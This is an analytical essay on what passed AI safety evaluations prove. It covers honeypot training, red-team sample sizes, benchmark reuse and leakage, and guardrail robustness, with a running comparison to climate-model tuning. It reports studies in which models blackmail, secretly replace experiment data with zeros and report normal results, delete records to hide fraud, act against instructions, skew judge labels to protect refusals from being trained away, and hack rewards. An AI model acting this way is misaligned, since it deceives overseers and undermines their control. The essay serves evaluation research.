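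When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported only two deceptive actions across about 52,000 honeypot prompts. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute the model's near-zero blackmail rate to training on synthetic honeypots, which changes how to read the 2025 results. They add that in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

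Anthropic hints at this in the system card, saying that its safety training had come to cover behaviours "broadly similar to some of those tested here". It also reports there that Sonnet 4.5 scored over 50% better than Sonnet 4 on the main measure of misbehaviour in automated audits. The later experiments suggest that the honeypot and audit scores improved for different reasons, though a reader of the card could easily conclude that the reason was the same. Honeypot training alone did not improve the audit score. Other changes to Sonnet 4.5's training probably did, and only an experiment that changed one set of training data at a time could separate the two effects.

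### Advice, principles and stories

The last row of the table shows a model trained on very different data, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more freely without human approval. The model has no tools and never has to decide whether to misbehave. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice reduced honeypot misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of near copies did, and the resulting model did better in the audits than either model trained on near copies.

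This result depended on more than the subject of the examples. After drafting each response, the team had Claude rewrite it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, little better than the original 22%. When the team instead skipped the step in which Claude improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, which could differ from the 1% with both steps only by chance.

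The team also tried teaching the constitution more directly. They took a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and trained it on artificial documents that discuss the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. They mixed in fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Finally, they trained the model on a general set of chats so that it could hold a conversation. Some of their results were:

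- A large set of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.
- In a comparison of datasets of different sizes, more than 300 million tokens reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million.
- Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

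These rates can't be compared directly with those in the table, because they come from different starting models and mostly measure blackmail alone. A rate of 19% is also far from safe. But the fall from 65% to 19% is better evidence of a general change than the fall from 22% to 1% after training on near copies of the evaluation scenarios. A model trained on near copies could learn to pass by recognising the scenarios' structure, which the documents and stories didn't share.

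Other tests support the same conclusion. Training a smaller model on constitutional documents and then on high-quality chat examples improved its results on every measure in a short version of the automated audit. The improvement persisted after reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

Still, the honeypots weren't an independent test even of the advice data. The team developed these data to fix this fault, starting from a description of an AI willing to take extreme action in its own interests. They also compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, so the best score is probably partly due to luck. Subel and Zanna's mid-Holocene test became less independent in the same way when they used it to help select networks. The audits are therefore more important evidence that the advice worked, although Anthropic's staff designed those too.

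Claude Opus 4.5 received the new kinds of training but no honeypot-like prompts, and Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved in 0% of the honeypot tests. Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well, with two deceptive actions in 52,000 prompts, but the Opus 4.5 result is better evidence about behaviour outside the tests because Opus 4.5 had not practised on similar ones. It is still weaker evidence than it looks, since models often recognise these scenarios as tests. For that reason, Anthropic no longer treats the honeypots as its main evidence on agentic misalignment. It also declined to publish full honeypot results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the other model it had trained on similar scenarios, according to an extract from that model's system card on programmer Simon Willison's blog.

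### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

A model can also pass a test that nobody trained it on and still have a fault, if its training differs from its use. In Anthropic's November 2025 paper on reward hacking, models learned to find shortcuts that satisfy the literal requirements of a task but not their purpose, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. These models went on to misbehave in other ways. After safety training with chat-style prompts, they behaved well in chat-style evaluations but still misbehaved when they worked as agents.

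An evaluator who had only chat-style tests would have concluded that the training had solved the problem, even if none of the test prompts had been used in training. The tests would have missed the misbehaviour because they had the same format as the training data, and the misbehaviour occurred in a different format. Held-out data from the same climate mislead modellers in a similar way when the climate changes.

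Kutasov and colleagues tested a simple remedy for this gap. They took existing safety-training tasks, mostly chats containing a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them, yet the honeypot score improved faster during training than with the plain chats. The small gain suggests that more varied safety training carries over better to new situations. The team doesn't claim that any of its methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

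### New failures in summer 2026

By 2026, the newer Claude models rarely blackmailed anyone in the original scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures. They wrote new scenarios, used an auditing model to run them on models from six developers, and read the transcripts themselves. They describe four kinds of failure.

In the first scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent to training. The project leader overrules it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, let the training finish, and reported a normal result. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly whether the training had used the approved data.

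In the second scenario, which concerns fraud, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and wants the agent to help hide this from investors. Some models deleted the payment from the company's records. In other runs, a model went too far the other way and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

In the third case, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result and its managers reject the agent's complaint. When the system blocked Claude Opus 4.5 from emailing outsiders, the model gave a nervous employee evidence and helped her word a public question that would expose the problem.

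The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each kind of unauthorised action for four of the models.

| Action | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with the experiment, openly or secretly | 8 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Altering records to hide the payment | 2 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

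Secret interference was much rarer than open interference. It happened in 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and in none of the other three models' runs. The last row excludes Opus 4.5's coaching of the employee because the researchers could not reliably score it automatically.

The fourth failure affects evaluations. Developers often use one AI model as a judge to score another. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance, and asked whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt stated that a "no" would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When a "yes" had this consequence instead, the error rate was 3.3%. A stricter definition of following an instruction greatly reduced the errors.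 But a developer who uses such a judge to filter training data or score a safety evaluation could get a wrong label because of the label's expected consequences.

Fixing the original scenarios did not remove every serious fault. Opus 4.5 had a perfect honeypot score, yet it interfered with the experiment in 8 of 20 runs. It did so openly and in response to an ethical concern, which is much less alarming than blackmail, but the interference was still unauthorised.

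The study can't show how common such faults are, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would provoke misbehaviour and revised them with particular models in mind, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against using the results to rank models. Even zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The published rates cover only recent models, so they don't show whether the new safety training made these failures rarer than they would have been in Claude 4.

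Lynch and colleagues want researchers to build fixed, shared versions of these scenarios, which would allow fairer comparisons between models. These versions would also give developers a new set of known tests to train on. The transcripts are already public.

### A guardrail that failed on new prompts

Guardrails, which are separate models that check requests for harmful content before a chatbot answers them, can also do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the best result, but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Because there were only 145 new prompts, each score on them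 has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Young suggests that the guardrails may have been fitted too closely to public benchmarks, or even trained on them, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts may simply have been harder. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A guardrail that had not been trained on any benchmark might still catch the request for the script but miss the question about the database, which could be an honest one.

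The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through would therefore score much better on the public set, even if it were equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. The last two columns of this table correct for this by giving estimates for harmful prompts alone, based on the assumption that each guardrail handled the ten new harmless prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts in general.

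| Guardrail | Public, all | New, all | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the correction removes nearly all of a 26-point drop. For Qwen3Guard-8B it makes no such difference, so its collapse is real.

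Greater difficulty probably explains part of that collapse, because the other two strong guardrails also lost about 40 points or more. But Qwen3Guard-8B was the best of the three on public prompts and the worst on new ones, 14 points behind Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. Harder prompts alone would not so easily explain this reversal, since one would expect the best guardrail to keep its lead. The reversal suggests that Qwen3Guard-8B's public score depended more on features peculiar to public prompts than the others' did. However, 145 prompts are too few to be sure, and the guardrails may also have different rules about what counts as harmful.

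Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small drop in performance between the two sets is only a weak reason to recommend it, although Young describes it as the best at generalising. It correctly identified only about half of the harmful prompts in either set, so it had little accuracy to lose. It also wrongly blocked a quarter of the harmless prompts. It seems to have given no usable verdict on more than a third of the harmful prompts, and in some cases it wrote the harmful content itself.

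A check that varied only the instructions around the prompts would have missed Qwen3Guard-8B's weakness. Young tried seven versions of those instructions, and the model's overall accuracy changed by one percentage point.

A better experiment would separate novelty from difficulty, much as the four runs with old and new cloud schemes separate a scheme from its tuning. Researchers would rewrite the public prompts in the professional style of the new ones, and write new prompts in the blunt style of the public ones. If guardrails caught the new blunt prompts as often as the public ones, difficulty would explain most of the drop. If guardrails missed many of the new blunt prompts, their public scores would reflect more familiarity with the benchmarks.

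## What a passed safety evaluation supports

Suppose a developer avoids the problems that may have inflated Qwen3Guard-8B's public score. The testers draw prompts at random from real users' requests, and nobody uses those prompts to train the model or to choose between versions. Even if the finished model responds safely to every prompt, what the result supports depends on how many prompts were tested.

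### How many prompts it takes

Call an unsafe response a failure, and suppose the model fails on a share p of such requests. If the prompts are independent draws, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a failure rate p at the usual 5% level, testers need enough prompts to bring this chance below 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, so testers need 299 prompts. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. When p is small, the number of prompts is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

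A model with a 1% failure rate would probably fail at least once in 299 prompts, so passing all of them is good evidence against that rate. But a model with a 0.5% failure rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a 0.1% rate would pass 74% of the time. At 0.1%, a million requests would produce about 1,000 unsafe responses.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this arithmetic to list the claims a developer may make after a run with no failures. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour.) The table shows how many prompts must be run without a failure to support each claim.

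| Claim | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

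The rows about odds compare the stated failure rate with half that rate. For example, a clean run of 138 prompts is twice as likely if the model fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time. Kaur uses the stakes to calculate how much a developer's evidence must shift the odds. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start with even odds, the evidence must shift the odds by a factor of 100.

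The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to support every claim in the first column, only one in the second and none in the others. However, a developer can state an upper limit on the failure rate after any run with no harmful outputs. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the limit is 0.57%. Kaur recommends publishing this limit instead of just reporting that no harmful outputs occurred.

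For very rare failures, adding more prompts becomes impractical. If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't double the odds when the failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, but thinks developers should rely on other kinds of evidence where it might be.

Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who consider them almost worthless. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is less surprising than it sounds because a model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. But at a failure rate of 0.01%, a single failure is about 26 times as informative as a clean run.

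Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes far more prompts. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%.

### What the count assumes

These numbers assume that the prompts are independent, which they often aren't. Test writers commonly produce many variations on one template, and a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others too. A standard approximation for the effective number of prompts is

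n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. That is too few to reject a failure rate of 1%.

Even counting the trials can be difficult. According to the Claude 2 model card, which Kaur cites, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response (between 0.3% and 3.1%), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

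The prompts also have to resemble the requests the model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to each other as to the real queries. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with. But without reason to think that test prompts represent real use, a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in real use. For example, no number of chat prompts would have exposed the reward-hacking models that behaved well in chat but misbehaved when they had tools.

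Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can learn more from fewer trials, but a hundred variations, each based on the last response, count as one trial. The value of that trial depends on how well the method distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign of adaptive attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine, as much as they would with about 4,400 fixed prompts for a failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

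Developers can find out how often a method succeeds against unsafe models by trying it on a model they know to be unsafe. According to Kaur, they often build such models but almost never publish the result. Even that check would overstate the method's power if the model under test recognised the evaluation and behaved better because of it.

### Choosing the best of many versions

So far, nobody has used the prompts to choose the model. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 1.8% chance of getting through 200 prompts without a failure, since 0.98²⁰⁰ is about 0.018. Suppose instead that a developer trains 50 variants, all with a failure rate of 2%, and releases one that passes. If the variants fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is

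1 − (1 − 0.0176)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.59

The developer therefore has a 59% chance of finding a variant with a perfect score, even though all the variants are equally safe.

Real checkpoints share most of their training and tend to fail on the same prompts, so each extra checkpoint adds less to the probability that at least one passes by chance than an independent one would. If the 50 variants behaved like ten independent ones, that probability would be 16%, and if they were identical, it would be 1.8%. To work out the figure for a real model, an outsider would need to know how many versions the developer tested and how similar they were.

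A larger test can make up for this kind of selection. Testers need 149 prompts without a failure to reject a 2% failure rate for a single model, and 341 to keep below 5% the chance that any of 50 independent variants with that rate passes. The developer could also choose a variant by any method and then test it once on 200 new prompts. A model with a 2% failure rate would again pass only 1.8% of the time.

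Selection of this kind has affected Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models based on users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the final version's score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed that a company could gain this way even if its variants were identical or nearly so. These scores measure user preference, not safety, but choosing the best of several safety scores can inflate the result in the same way.

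*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes how well the winner did on the examples used to select it from how well a winner would do on fresh data, on average, if the developer repeated the whole search. A published score might measure either. The second is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the developer's process, and the paper proposes estimating it by splitting the data repeatedly.

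### Test sets that developers reuse

The calculation for 50 variants assumes that the developer makes them all before seeing any scores. Usually, as at Anthropic, developers look at the scores and then decide what to train next.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing held-out data can make a useless classifier appear to work. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to predict new labels more than 50% of the time. They used half the records for training and held out the other half. They then looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, checked each one against the held-out half, and kept the best 500 that passed. The classifier built from these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out data but 50%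 on fresh data. The held-out score was too high because the same data had been used to choose the attributes.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm that reveals less about the held-out data. It compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. In the experiment, this prevented the overfitting, and the analyst could still find real patterns when there were any.

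Experience with image recognition was more reassuring. Researchers had tuned models to the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on 10,000 new images collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because their developers had seen more results. But the more accurate models tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and accuracy returned almost to its original level when they used only the easiest ones.

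Recent experiments on ordinary tuning mostly agree. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing training settings by test score with choosing them by score on a separate validation set, using 36,000 small models trained on image and language tasks. Using the test set inflated the scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between repeated runs, and it barely changed the rankings. In almost half of the runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, both methods chose the same settings. However, each search covered only 30 settings, and the largest language model had 142 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot.

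The developer's aim also matters. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer. The agents used the same validation data repeatedly but mostly did not overfit to them. In most cases, a new agent that had never seen those data could match the result from a 32-token description of the winning method, which was too short to hold much detail about quirks of the data. When the researchers instead gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used.

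Safety evaluations often report several scores, such as those for deception, harmful requests and unnecessary refusals. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that reporting several scores can make it much riskier to reuse a test set. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. This is because each new way of weighting the criteria can put another model first, and that result can reveal something about the test.

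They then attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random systems, each of which chose between two existing models for each prompt, and combining the successful ones. When the leaderboard showed results on several criteria, the attack produced a false winner 95% of the time. A false winner is a system that ranks first on the reused data but not on held-out data. The rate was 49% when the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

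Most of this reassuring evidence concerns accuracy and rankings. Inflating a score by one percentage point hardly matters when two models score 80% and 85%, but it can make a claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time false. A preserved ranking doesn't show that a model is safe, because the safest of ten models may still be unsafe.

### Test items in the training data

Unlike the ImageNet models, some language models appear to have trained on the questions used to test them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four base models for this by giving each one a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing. After answering, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test and their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, this way, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original.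 DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting the answer to every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway.

Hiding tests doesn't necessarily keep their contents from a model either. In nine of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included apparent rules from the hidden tests that were neither in the instructions nor in anything else it had read during the task. The same happened in one task with the earlier Kimi K3.

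Rewriting the questions can show how much a model depends on familiar ones. *VeRA* (2026) generated new versions of existing problems and tested 16 models. On the AIME problems from 2024, the average score fell by 14 percentage points and every model did worse. On another benchmark, the average hardly changed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used newly written school arithmetic problems and found drops of up to 8%, but little or no overfitting in the leading models of the time.

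These benchmarks all measure ability. Their results show that leakage can be severe in one model or benchmark and negligible in another, so there is no standard correction for a safety score. Developers of safety evaluations would have to check for leakage in each case.

### What the score rewards

A score can mislead even if the test is new and large. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of agents at work and asks whether each is safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model identifies):

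F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rule that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so its F1 is 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models that gave enough valid answers, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but had an F1 of only 0.702, because it missed a larger share of the unsafe ones. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, no better than guessing.

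Different benchmarks also rank different models as safest. The table shows four of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: resistance to hidden instructions | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
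| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst result for recognising safe records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. That may explain part of Llama's score, though Wang and colleagues don't test this for individual models.

The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so disagreement between them doesn't make any of them invalid. AgentHarm scores did agree with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by standard tricks. After allowing for the models' general knowledge, the rank correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. A good AgentHarm score is therefore some evidence that a model will refuse other harmful requests, but not that it will ignore instructions hidden in a web page.

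Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

A safety score sometimes measures a service's filters instead of the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark with regularly renewed prompts, because filters in the companies' services blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The scores are relevant to customers who use the models through those filters, but they give no evidence about how the models would have responded.

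### What developers disclose

Readers can allow for tuning and selection only if they know about them. Climate modellers were slow to provide this information. Hourdin and colleagues note that CMIP's fifth round did not require groups to document their tuning. They suggest that many modellers saw tuning as an unavoidable but dirty part of the work, and that some may have feared helping people who dispute climate projections.

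For the sixth round, Hourdin and colleagues asked each group to publish a document on its tuning strategy and targets, including how it achieved the energy balance, how far it used the twentieth-century warming trend, and where it had to push a parameter to its limits. They also suggested publishing two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. Mauritsen and Roeckner's account of how they tuned the Hamburg model provides much of what Hourdin and colleagues wanted.

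AI companies publish many safety results but often leave out what readers need to interpret them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated. Kaur proposes a standard form that would include these figures, the testing method, and the strongest claim the result supports.

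That form would still not reveal whether an evaluation had influenced the model. A system card would reveal this only if it listed the evaluations that developers used to design training data or choose between versions, and the number of versions they tested. Anthropic gave a good example of the first kind of disclosure when it stated that it had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like prompts but had not trained Claude Opus 4.5 on any. Fregonara and colleagues similarly think that machine-learning researchers should openly report tuning on a test set.

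### Private tests and outside assessors

If an independent organisation keeps the test prompts private, developers can't train on them. Developers can still learn from repeated scores, so the organisation also has to limit what it reveals. It could report only whether a new model beats the previous best. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents that received only this information did as well as agents that saw full scores. But safety developers usually need to see the failures to fix them. They could use a public set of prompts to find faults and reserve the private set for the finished model.

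Private sets also need renewing once developers have learned from them, and the new prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones. The updated prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* were harder on average than the originals, especially for the models that complied most readily with harmful requests.

Outside assessors can check things that test scores don't show. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

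In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If their access extends to training records, assessors at either company could find out how many versions the developer tested and which evaluations it used to guide training. They could then judge how much evidence of safety a clean result provides, even if they had to leave some details out of their reports.

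## How far the comparison between climate tuning and safety evaluation holds

Climate modellers adjust a model until it matches chosen measurements, and AI developers adjust training until a model does well on evaluations they know. Both then report that the model does well on the same or closely related data, and want to draw conclusions about conditions nobody has observed yet. But the adjustment can produce these results whether or not the model would do well in the new conditions. An assessor who asks which evaluations guided a language model's training therefore has the same worry as a reader who asks which observations a climate model was tuned to.

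| Climate modelling | Language models |
|---|---|
| Tuned parameters | Weights (the numbers adjusted in training) |
| Tuning targets, such as the energy balance | Safety evaluations that developers consult |
| Held-out years | Held-out scenarios |
| A changed climate | Deployment |

Safety evaluations match tuning targets only loosely, because they may influence a model only through the developers who read the results.

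In *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026) connect the two fields in the opposite direction by proposing to test learned weather and climate models with methods from language-model safety research, such as changing a network's internal features to see how its output responds. They worry that a high benchmark score doesn't show whether a model represents the right physical processes. For example, a network could predict ground-level ozone from its correlation with temperature, then fail when wildfire smoke changes that correlation. They report that a version of Microsoft's Aurora model forecasts individual air pollutants well up to five days ahead but does not preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone.

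Kelp and colleagues borrow methods from AI safety. Using climate tuning to draw a lesson about safety scores as evidence is a separate step, and several differences between the fields could undermine it.

### Physical laws and flexible networks

Physical laws limit what a conventional climate model can do. Whatever values the modellers choose for the cloud parameters, the simulated air still moves according to the equations of fluid mechanics. No such laws limit a language model's behaviour, and a few million words of extra training can change it considerably.

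This flexibility makes a language model's good scores weaker evidence by the likelihood criterion. Climate models can have the same problem even though they obey physical laws. CM3w, for example, matched past warming because its errors cancelled.

But physical laws provide checks that need no observations of the future. Kelp and colleagues want developers of Earth science models to report, for instance, whether a model conserves mass within a stated tolerance, and whether raising emissions in the input raises the pollutant in the output. AI safety has nothing as firm as the conservation of mass. The nearest equivalent may be evaluation invariance, a term used in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by cheema (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong. A model has this property if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Testers can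 check for it by changing only the details that suggest a test. A model could pass this check and still be consistently harmful, just as a climate model can conserve energy and still simulate clouds incorrectly.

### Rare failures and attackers

Most scores for climate models are averages, so a global error score hardly changes if the model is badly wrong in one grid box. Someone who only wants to project global temperature can often accept that error, but a single seriously harmful act by an AI agent may be unacceptable.

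People also need climate models to predict extremes such as heatwaves and floods, so the contrast with safety evaluation is smaller than it first appears. Kelp and colleagues cite evidence that AI weather models do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, despite equal or better average skill. In both fields, good average performance is weak evidence about rare events. Safety conclusions depend on rare events more often, and evaluators need thousands of trials to measure them.

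Another difference is that some users search for prompts that defeat a language model's safety training, whereas nobody steers the atmosphere towards the conditions a climate model handles worst. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Most users would never see a failure, but an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one prompt that works, and can then reuse or share it. A failure rate measured on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve.

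Attackers have good reason to look for situations that the safety training did not cover. Climate tuning has no counterpart to this, so the comparison understates the difficulty for AI developers and does not make a tuned safety score any more trustworthy.

### New scenarios and fast feedback

In other respects safety evaluators are better off than climate modellers. Modellers have only one observed climate record, which they have all seen, but evaluators can write new scenarios whenever they like. If a developer has trained on the old scenarios, an outsider can replace them.

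This advantage is real but limited, because new scenarios written by the same method are like extra years from the same climate. Evaluators can use them to detect that a model has memorised particular prompts, but not to learn how it will behave in situations the method never produces. Perfect-model tests in climate science have a similar limit, however many simulations researchers run.

Deployment also gives AI developers feedback within days, whereas climate scientists must wait decades to check a projection for 2100. This feedback can reveal faults that tests miss. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed its Claude Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only during that use, which the company was monitoring. The institute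 concludes that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them.

Feedback is fast only if somebody notices the failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of test runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

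Seven months is still much shorter than several decades, which weakens the comparison. Developers can correct a language model after a failure that does limited damage. The comparison is closest for failures that are hard to notice, or so harmful that developers need to prevent even the first one.

### Models that recognise a test

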